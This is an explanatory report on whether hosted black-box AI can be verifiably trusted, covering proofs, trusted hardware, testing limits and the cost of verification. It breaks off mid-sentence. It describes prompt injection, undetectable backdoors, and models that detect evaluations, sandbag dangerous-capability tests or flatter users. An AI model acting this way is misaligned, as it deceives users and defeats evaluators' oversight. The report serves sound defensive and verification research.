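# Can a trustworthy black-box AI be built, and does verifiable trust cost less than simpler assurance?

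## What a trustworthy black box would have to guarantee

A black-box AI is an AI system whose weights, data or reasoning the people relying on it cannot inspect. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Most large language models reach their users as black boxes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on hosted models, that few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to run such a model, so a provider runs it and sells access through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. The customer sees only the reply and the bill, and has to trust the provider about which model wrote the reply, what settings it used, and who else could read the question.

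A relying party is anyone who must act on a black-box system's output or give it data, such as a hospital, an auditor, a regulator or a rival state. It can accept conventional assurance, which means contracts, reputation, certification, human auditors, a trusted host or physical inspection. Or it can ask for verifiable trust, which means evidence it can check itself without having to believe the provider. Whether anyone can supply such evidence for a system that stays closed, and whether doing so costs less than conventional assurance, depends on what the evidence has to establish.

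### Secret, or not understood

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for a human to comprehend, because it is proprietary, or both, a distinction Cynthia Rudin drew in an appendix to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, appears to be secret but not complicated. When a large language model's weights are published, anyone can read them and still be unable to tell why the model gave a particular answer. The leading hosted models are both secret and poorly understood. Jenna Burrell had earlier named another source of opacity, technical illiteracy, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, but someone relying on a model can overcome it by hiring an expert.

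When a model is kept secret, outsiders need evidence that a particular set of hidden weights produced a particular answer, which cryptography and protected hardware can in principle supply. When nobody understands how a model works, they need evidence about how it behaves, such as tests, a track record or study of its internals, and cryptography is little help. A court could have proof that the same secret formula scored every defendant and learn nothing from it about whether the formula is fair. Rudin notes that a simple proprietary model is easy to reverse-engineer, so an owner who wants to keep it secret has a reason to make it complicated.

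### Where the question came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) notes that outsiders could not hold AI companies to the ethics principles they had adopted. It proposes replacing these principles with verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out false and whose likelihood outsiders can judge from evidence and argument. The paper sorts the ways developers could back up such claims into institutions (such as outside auditors), software (such as logs and computing on encrypted data) and hardware (secure chips for machine learning). It also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified and that a developer's trustworthiness depends partly on its values.

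The problem became practical in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the leading developers then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitment but warned that much would depend on how companies carried it out. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for editorial control and independence from the companies under review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see it instead. But customer data and model architecture stayed off limits to METR, the nonprofit with the deepest access, according to the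 Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. When OpenAI named four assessors in November, researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the access fell far short of the promise.

In May 2026 two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop for over 100 researchers and engineers on the assurance and verification of AI development. According to the organisers' account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants discussed cryptographic proofs, protected hardware, rerunning computations, and sensors that infer a data centre's activity from its power consumption. They were most interested in a narrow application, proving which version of a model is running, because it looked technically tractable and commercially useful.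 Anthropic had already pledged a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. The account acknowledges that many of the other approaches are not ready for use at scale.

### Six guarantees and how each one fails

Suppose a hospital sends one million requests a year to a hosted language model. Each request is about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of a billion tokens a year, many of them from patient records. An outside evaluator has tested and approved the model, but the provider will not release the weights. The hospital needs six guarantees to know that the approved model is the one answering its requests and that the records do not leak.

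Identity means that the answer came from the promised model. A provider has a motive to break this guarantee by substituting a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formalised the detection of such swaps as a research problem. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a provider can serve the promised model, a degraded copy (typically one with its weights rounded to fewer digits) or a cheaper model, or switch between them from one request to the next.

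There is evidence of something like this in the market. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's official API and about 37% through all three resellers they examined. Of 24 reseller endpoints, 45.83% failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues caution that a poor score does not identify the model that was running, and that a fingerprint matching another model supports the suspicion of a swap without proving it. A hospital buying directly from the developer presumably runs less risk than one buying from an anonymous reseller, but it could not easily detect a swap. As TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, if a provider diverts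 only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, no single reply will show it.

Most remedies start from a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that fixes them without revealing them. The evaluator records the commitment of the model it approved, and the hospital then asks for evidence that the model with that commitment answered. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) requires the commitment before the query, because a provider that commits afterward could answer with the cheap model and run the approved one only to produce the evidence.

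Integrity means that nobody altered the computation. The doctor can still get a wrong answer from the right weights if somebody inserts hidden instructions ahead of the question, changes the rule for picking words, or edits the reply before it arrives. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, defines the guarantee in the standard cryptographic way. If *f*<sub>W</sub>(*x*) is the output of the model with weights *W* on input *x*, a cheating provider with realistic computing power must have only a negligible chance of getting any other output past the check. Relying parties buy proofs to get this property, which is called soundness.

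The definition assumes that there is one right output, but production systems choose words partly at random, and their chips may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets a goal that better fits these systems. The provider would publish a commitment to a whole configuration, including weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. It would then prove that a computation consistent with that configuration generated the visible reply. It would also prove that the share of computation outside rounding tolerance and the share of tokens that break the word-choice rule each stay under a public threshold. The proof must not reveal even the number of layers in the model.

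Zhou and colleagues combine identity, integrity and honest billing in a condition they call service integrity. For every request *x* in the customer's workload it requires

D(S(*x*), M\*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here M\* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answers, D measures how far apart their distributions of possible replies are, and ε is a tolerance. The provider must also charge according to the published price. Defining M\* takes care because honest providers adjust settings too. TokenRhythm Technologies found that one model's own developer applied an undeclared penalty on repeated words. A hospital that wants integrity therefore has to name the settings in its contract as well as the model.

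The provider may want this evidence as much as the customer does. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) observes that a provider that fulfilled its contract cannot prove it while the weights stay closed. The paper also extends the guarantee back to fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's data, because a provider can be honest in one process and cheat in the other.

Confidentiality means that inputs and weights stay hidden from those with no right to them. It can fail in at least four ways. The provider's staff may read the records. Other customers may infer them from response times, because hosted models store work on recently processed text and can respond faster to a request that opens with the same words. An eavesdropper on the network can reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the data packets. Customers can steal proprietary weights by sending well-chosen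 queries. Zhou and colleagues document attacks of the last three kinds; the provider's staff need no attack to read the records. A proof of integrity prevents none of these failures. In *NanoZK* the provider still processes the customer's text in the clear, as with an ordinary API, so the provider would see every record the hospital sent, even if every proof were valid.

Bounded output is a fixed limit on how much information may leave the system. A model that has read a confidential file and may write free text can leak the file in its reply, either openly or hidden in the choice of words. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) let a model compare two private numbers and reply only "first" or "second", which is one bit per run. The limit must also cover the number of runs, because a party that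 can repeat the comparison with numbers of its own choosing can halve the range each time and find the other's 32-bit number in 32 runs. The hospital needs full replies for its own doctors, so its limit belongs on the channel back to the provider, which could carry, for example, a token count for billing but no text.

When most people call an AI trustworthy, they mean that it is guaranteed to behave correctly on both ordinary and hostile inputs. A model that misreads a dose fails on an ordinary input. It fails on a hostile one when, for example, a referral letter contains an instruction to leave out an allergy and the model follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to Zhou and colleagues, nothing in current models enforces the boundary between instructions and data, because both arrive as tokens in a single sequence.

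The last guarantee is that the model has no hidden purpose. An attacker who controls some of the training data can plant a backdoor, a rare trigger that makes the model behave differently. A hidden purpose may also arise in training without anyone intending it. Apollo Research studies this second possibility, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people into OpenAI for four months. They are to examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the people controlling them, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. A model with a hidden purpose may pass every ordinary test, and there are theoretical limits on what any finite set of tests can rule out.

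Identity and integrity are computation guarantees, which together establish that a stated model ran unmodified on a stated input. Confidentiality and bounded output concern where data went rather than what the model computed, but they belong in the same group because a relying party can verify them by checking machinery, without judging the quality of the answers. Good behaviour and the absence of hidden purposes are behaviour guarantees, which require somebody to study the model itself. The hospital needs both kinds. The evaluator's approval is evidence about one set of weights under one set of settings, so it doesn't apply if another model answers. If the approved model does answer, the approval is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. If that model contains a backdoor, a perfect proof of computation will still certify that it ran unmodified, with the backdoor in place.

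Research has focused much more on the model's behaviour than on service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2% concentrate on behaviour and 13.3% on the other three areas combined. They sampled the behaviour literature only selectively, so the real imbalance is probably larger.

### The families of answers

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything about its secret inputs. The provider runs the model, translates the run into a long list of arithmetic conditions, and derives a short string, the proof, from them. The hospital checks the string against the commitment, its own request and the reply. If the conditions did not hold, the check would fail except with negligible probability. The hospital has to trust some mathematics and the software that implements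 it, but not the provider's honesty. The weights stay secret, though the provider still sees the patient record.

Secure multi-party computation addresses that gap. Andrew Yao introduced its founding example, the millionaires' problem, in 1982. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will disclose a fortune. Yao showed that they can exchange scrambled messages that reveal only the answer. Later protocols extend the idea to other functions and more parties, often by splitting each private input into random-looking shares that reveal nothing separately. With such a protocol, the hospital would contribute the record and the provider would contribute the weights, but only the hospital would learn the reply. A related technique, homomorphic encryption, lets the provider compute on encrypted data by itself. Both techniques mainly protect confidentiality. Zhou and colleagues note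 that research on cryptographic inference typically assumes a provider that is curious but follows the protocol. A provider that doesn't follow it could use the weights of a cheaper model, unless it also had to prove that the weights match the commitment.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read the data inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a report of which code is running there, signed with a key built into the hardware. The hospital would check the attestation, encrypt its request so that only the isolated part can decrypt it, and send it. In principle this provides identity, integrity and confidentiality. But the hospital has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and their handling of the keys, and the AViD organisers describe the protection against sophisticated physical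 attacks as typically limited. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined great power. An attestation is also of little use to someone who does not know what the attested code and weights are, so with closed weights the hospital depends on the evaluator to have examined the attested model.

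Shumailov and colleagues propose sealing a language model in an environment of this sort and using it as a neutral third party, an arrangement we can call a "trusted model environment". The parties agree on a model, a prompt and strict limits on inputs and outputs. Each then hands over its data, and the system keeps nothing afterwards. Such a model could settle questions too loosely worded for any cryptographic protocol, for example whether two confidential documents contradict each other. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the parties must rely on the model being capable and well behaved, so the behaviour guarantees are needed again. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the properties they require are only partly achievable at present.

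The simplest approach is recomputation, which means running the same model on the same input again and comparing the results. A spot check of randomly chosen cases may be enough to deter cheating. The checker needs both the weights and the inputs, and the hospital may not have the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* addresses this by placing the checker in a TEE on the provider's premises. An honest rerun may also differ slightly from the original because of the same rounding and randomness that complicate the definition of integrity, so the comparison needs either a tolerance or a way to make the model's output exactly repeatable.

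Conventional assurance covers everything else. The hospital can write confidentiality and a named model into the contract, ask for a certificate, send an auditor, or have a host it trusts run the model. These methods can address questions that no proof can, such as whether the provider's staff are competent or whether its managers ignore warnings. But they can also leak information. Harack observes that a human inspector remembers what he saw, whereas the parties can examine code in advance and satisfy themselves that it will reveal only the agreed result. The hospital may also have limited choice between the families of assurance. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that a customer needs the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. Contracts also require the provider's cooperation, but every provider already signs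 them.

### What counts as cost

A hospital pays fixed costs, such as an annual audit or the engineering work to install a proof system, however many requests it sends. Each additional request adds a marginal cost. If the fixed cost is *F* a year, the marginal cost is *m* and the hospital sends *n* requests a year, each request costs *F*/*n* + *m*. Every $100,000 of fixed cost adds ten cents per request for a hospital that sends a million requests, but ten dollars for a clinic that sends 10,000. The cheapest method for a large hospital may therefore not be the cheapest for a small clinic.

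Overhead is the resources a checked computation uses divided by the resources the same computation uses unchecked. An overhead of 1 means checking adds nothing, and 1.2 means it adds a fifth. The figure can't be interpreted without its baseline, because the same method will have a far smaller overhead when compared with a slow, unoptimised model than with a tuned production server.

Residual risk is what can still go wrong after every check has passed. If the hospital relies on zero-knowledge proofs, the approved model may still give bad advice, and the provider can read the records. With a TEE, someone with physical access to the machine may extract the keys. With a contract, the provider may cheat undetected, and the hospital can collect damages only if the cheating is discovered. Prices are comparable only between methods that provide the same guarantee. For example, a proof of which model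 answered can't replace a clause that protects patient records.

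## What theory permits and rules out

A hospital that wants to check a hosted model has far less computing power than the machine running it. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985, deal with this situation. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a prover with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a verifier, a program with limited time, that a statement is true. They exchange messages over several rounds, and the verifier uses randomness to choose its questions so that the prover cannot prepare for them.

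### Checking a machine stronger than the checker

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He can check her claim even though he cannot see colour at all. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is just under one in a million.

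An interactive proof needs two properties, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state for the answers of a trained model. Write *F*\*(*x*) for the correct answer to question *x*. Completeness means that some honest prover can get the correct answer accepted:

Pr[V accepts (*x*, *F*\*(*x*))] = 1 for every *x*.

Soundness means that no prover can get a wrong answer accepted, except with a small probability *s*:

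Pr[V accepts (*x*, *y*)] ≤ *s* for every *x*, every *y* ≠ *F*\*(*x*) and every prover.

"Every prover" includes one that has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power, so the guarantee covers black boxes. A wrong answer fails the check regardless of who trained the model, what its weights are or whether it contains a backdoor, so the verifier needs none of that information. The verifier must use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the whole computation itself. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory has an interactive proof, though the prover may need an unreasonable amount of time.

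Amit and colleagues trained models to supply such proofs themselves, because a model's average score doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. A student may know that a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, but not whether it got this one right. They chose a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair of numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. By that equation, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer can therefore never pass, which makes *s* zero.

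A small transformer trained without proofs answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. When Amit and colleagues trained it on examples that included proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. Rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3%. Training on proofs that also included intermediate steps of the calculation produced the best result, 96.0%. That version answered 98.6% of questions correctly, so about 2.6% of its answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. A user who accepts only proven answers would have to discard them.

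Each capability needed its own model, which Amit and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A deeper restriction is that somebody must write the verifier by hand, which requires a definition of *F*\*. Some questions about AI have one. Proof systems for neural networks can check whether a particular model produced a particular reply because the model's own arithmetic defines the right output. A maximum dose in milligrams per kilogram is also precise. But there is no precise definition of an important omission from a summary of a referral letter, and cryptography cannot supply one.

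In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to extend the theory to tasks of this last kind. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings are hidden, and ask whether a verifier can check a long task while consulting the human only a few times. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that this is impossible in general, because the result may depend on every one of the human's answers, and the verifier then has to check them all.

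Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility by requiring the task to be robust, meaning the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. Roughly, the prover commits to all the judgements it claims the human would make and proves that its result follows from them, and the verifier asks the real human about a random sample of those judgements. In the version that needs the fewest questions, which assumes a prover with realistic computing power, the number of questions grows with 1/ε, however long the document is. For a contract whose overall verdict would stay the same even if 1% of its passages were misjudged, the human would answer a constant multiple of 100 questions.

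Medical summaries are often not robust in this sense. One missed allergy can turn a safe prescription into a dangerous one, and then the impossibility result applies again. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when the judges are unreliable, but not when the outcome depends on a single fact. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses the checks to train a model or assumes a checker who makes no mistakes. Doctors who read a hundred summaries a day do make mistakes.

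### What clean tests can establish

Where nobody can define correctness in advance, people can still recognise failures when they see them, and so they test. Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction *p* of requests, and an evaluator tries *n* requests drawn independently from the ones the hospital really sends. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

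(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

At a million requests a year, three million trials would equal three years of the hospital's traffic. If a doctor needed one minute to check each reply, the checking would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work. Even then, the hospital could still expect as many as one failure a year. Software can check much faster when it can recognise the failure, such as a dose above the limit, but in most of those cases a verifier could have checked every answer anyway.

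The bound also depends on the trials resembling real use, which an adversary can prevent. Suppose a backdoor activates only when the input contains a secret 128-bit string. The chance that three million random trials include the string is about one in 10<sup>32</sup>, so the model will pass. Its failure rate on random inputs is negligible, but an attacker who knows the string can make it fail every time.

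The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. It scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites research showing that language models can be prompted or trained to do badly on selected tests of dangerous abilities. Neither finding shows that a deployed model is hiding anything, but they mean an evaluator can't simply assume that results from three million test requests predict how the model will handle the next real one.

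### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings neither better tests nor inspection of the weights would expose a backdoor that random trials miss. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a model that is accurate on the bank's test data, but it keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get whatever decision it wants on any application by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

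Their first construction works for any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already relies on. Someone who can only query the original and backdoored models, without looking inside them, cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Even someone who has seen some of the doctored inputs cannot make a new one without the key. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

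The second construction does withstand inspection. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even given the weights, the data and those random numbers. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of model, one based on random features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Their proof does not show whether someone could do the same to a large language model trained in the usual way.

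They also considered defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer could demand a proof that the training ran correctly and that its random numbers were really random. Producing that proof would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, and it helps only if the customer has specified the whole procedure and is just renting computers. The customer could also train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but the signature-based kind survives this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes are, but a trainer who knows about the noise can design around it.

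Later research has found limits on one type of attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can convey a secret rule to the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The model then has to learn which inputs are triggers through ordinary training. A defender who has as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and learn the rule with the same error rate. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

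This is useful against outsiders who plant text on the web for a model to train on. It is less useful to the hospital, which would need a set of known triggers and full access to the weights. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover a dishonest provider who tampers with the random numbers or writes to the weights directly. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor through the weights, and that Christiano and colleagues (2025) obtained backdoors with no possible defence when the attacker may choose the model's function outright. The original result still applies to a provider that uses any of these other methods.

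### Whether anyone has to look inside

These results bear on an older dispute about how much access a relying party needs. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that being able to run a black-box model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that understanding its internals is neither. Shen defines trust as a prediction about whether a model will fulfil a contract, which consists of a task, a distribution of inputs and a standard of success. Anyone who can run the model on arbitrary inputs can gather direct evidence about this. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Reading the internals is a poor substitute, because complicated programs surprise even people who have studied them. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of bugs in his own code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

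The argument for sufficiency is sound if the number of queries doesn't matter. Shen concedes that in practice the effort can be enormous, and the 3/*n* bound shows how enormous for rare failures. If the contract says that the model must resist an attacker with a secret key, no feasible number of queries will reveal a breach through the signature-based backdoor. Shen also sets aside the situation in which another party with its own interests runs the model, calling it considerably more complex. The hospital is in that situation. On Shen's scale of access, a person who uses a closed model through a rate-limited web application is one level below what trust requires, because they can't run the model at will.

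Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/*n* bound is consistent with this because it assumes that the queries are sampled randomly from real use. An auditor with the weights can compute which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards failure, while an outsider has to find them by trial and error. She can train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed return. She can also look for evidence that a failure is absent, which querying cannot provide.

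Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An outsider can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen, while an insider can test whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's internal activity at all. If they can't, the model has nothing to adapt to. But a test may fail to detect them only because it was too weak. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis of internals to large models, and the second backdoor construction shows that for some models even complete access is not enough. Their paper establishes that inside access finds more problems, but it neither establishes nor claims that such access can certify there are none.

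Much of the disagreement comes from the word "sufficient". Shen applies it to trust in a specified task, while Casper and colleagues apply it to a rigorous audit of everything that might go wrong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between them. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the replies show how the system behaves, and asks in which contexts an auditor needs more. The auditor and the customer can also have different access. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor could run almost any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them, so a model could stay closed to the hospital but open to an auditor the hospital trusts.

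Konrad and colleagues think both camps ask too general a question. They want authorities to approve a particular use of a model, with named people responsible for it, and compare this to how societies treat surgeons. A hospital lets a surgeon operate based on evidence of her competence in a defined role, without needing a theory of her brain, then watches her results and can withdraw her permission. They add that a model's competence is uneven across similar-looking tasks. In one field experiment, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. A model might therefore deserve approval for drafting discharge letters but not for setting doses.

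Their scheme has six requirements: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring after release, a responsible actor, a route of appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when requirement *i* is met and 0 when it isn't, the deployment's score is min(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>6</sub>), so failing any one requirement blocks approval. This rule is demanding in practice. According to a review they cite, only 62 of 692 medical AI devices approved by the American regulator, or 9.0%, had a document describing a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

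For ordinary errors, this seems the most practical of the proposals, since a narrow domain makes the tests representative and monitoring keeps adding trials. The comparison with surgeons is weaker when somebody has planted the failure or the model has a hidden purpose. A surgeon's mistakes affect only her own patients, whereas a fault in a hosted model reaches every hospital that uses it, possibly on the same day. Monitoring and withdrawal work only after harm has occurred. That is tolerable if early failures are small and visible, but a backdoor's owner can make them large and hard to detect. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, but argue that it can't settle the question alone. They cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected from a model's internal activity and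 how well its answers reflected them. The gap is a reason to add other evidence, but not to drop the internal evidence.

Approval by domain also presupposes that the approved model is the one running, so this largely institutional scheme needs an identity guarantee underneath it.

### Proving behaviour for every input

Tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, but a mathematical proof could in principle cover all of it. Such a proof would show that the model's output has a given property for every input in a given set, whichever of those inputs an attacker chose. Researchers have made some progress towards this for small networks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) cites work by Gross and colleagues that uses an understanding of a model's internals to prove how well it performs, but notes that the approach does not yet scale even to the problems in the paper's own experiments, let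 alone to a leading language model.

David Dalrymple and colleagues named the more ambitious programme "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, and others can check that proof.

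An obvious objection is that nobody can prove the first two components. Konrad and colleagues argue that formal checks are decisive only within a specified formal system, and Shen warns that a proof can be almost perfectly correct and still have little relevance to what the user cares about. Suppose a system is proven never to recommend more than 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of recorded body weight. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds, the proof still holds, but the patient could get more than twice the permitted dose.

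Supporters of the programme can reply that the world model can be inexact as long as it allows for error, for example by requiring the dose to be safe for every body weight consistent with the patient's age and earlier measurements. The specification only has to cover the harms that must not happen, not everything good about medicine. Experts can also read and dispute both documents, which they can't do with an AI's billions of parameters. For narrow properties, it may not be necessary to prove anything about the AI itself. A short program that blocks every dose above the limit can be simple enough to verify completely, and it will block the dose whether it resulted from a mistake or a planted backdoor.

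The reply is convincing for doses, where the harm can be expressed as a number and the limit is known. It moves the remaining trust from the weights to a description that people can inspect, though the description may still be wrong. For the summary of a referral letter, the difficulty is in writing the specification, which would have to define which omissions matter for any patient with any illness. No one has written such a definition, and a model able to apply it would also need checking.

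## Measured costs of cryptographic proofs

A provider can prove that a particular model wrote a summary without defining a good summary, because the proof covers only the model's arithmetic. A language model multiplies its input by large tables of weights, applies a few simple functions to the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers to produce a score for every possible next token. The provider can prove that it did this arithmetic correctly, but producing the proof takes far more computation than generating the reply.

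### How to prove a reply

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the whole procedure for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Other proof systems use different components but mostly follow a similar plan.

A cryptographic proof requires a computation with exactly one correct result. Floating-point arithmetic on ordinary servers doesn't guarantee this, because its rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer version, in which each weight is a whole number between −127 and 127 and all rounding follows a fixed rule.

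The provider then commits to the weights. It arranges them in columns and lengthens each column with an error-correcting code, so that any two different columns, once encoded, differ in more than half of their places. It hashes the result into short digests, which change unpredictably if any of the data changes, and hashes these together until only a small fingerprint remains, which it publishes once. For every request, it also commits to the intermediate results of the computation in the same way.

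Next, the prover writes the computation as equations. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so numbers start again from zero when they reach it, as hours do on a clock. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations. For divisions and roundings, the prover supplies the answer and the verifier uses equations to check it. In an example from a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance*, the prover divides *x* by *y* by supplying a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, and the verifier checks that *x* = *qy* + *r*. Because numbers wrap around, a dishonest prover could substitute one number for another. Modulo 101, for instance, 166 and 65 are the same number. Solberg prevents this by setting limits on every quantity, so that neither side of an equation can reach the prime.

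Most of the model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a method called sumcheck proves it cheaply. Suppose the provider claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and AB = C = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define a blend of the four entries of C for any *x* and *y*:

C(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy*.

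When *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, this returns the original entries. The verifier picks other values at random, say *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, and gets C(3, 5) = 166. Blending the rows of A with *x* = 3 gives −2(1, 2) + 3(3, 4) = (7, 8), and blending the columns of B with *y* = 5 gives (10, 12). If C is right, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must equal 166, and it does. This example uses ordinary integers for readability.

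With large matrices even this sum is long, so the prover replaces it with a polynomial:

*g*(*k*) = (7 + *k*)(10 + 2*k*) = 70 + 24*k* + 2*k*².

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. It then picks a random *k*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 198. The claim about the whole product now depends on only one number from each matrix. The blended entry of A at (3, 4), which is 11, times the blended entry of B at (4, 5), which is 18, must equal 198.

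If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry, C(3, 5) would be 181, and the provider would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 181. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and Sable's verifier draws its random numbers from a set of about 2<sup>124</sup>, so the chance of hitting one of those points is negligible.

For a matrix 5,120 entries wide, like those in Qwen2.5-32B, the prover needs 13 such rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. B holds weights, so the prover must open the commitment at the blended entry. A holds the output of the previous step, so the proof of that step starts from the claim about A. The verifier follows these claims back through all the layers to the hospital's text, which it already has.

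Exponentials and other curved functions would take a great many equations. The prover looks their values up in a public table instead and proves that it used only entries in the table. Suppose that the table contains 2, 3 and 5 and the prover used 2 twice and 5 once. Then for any number *Z*,

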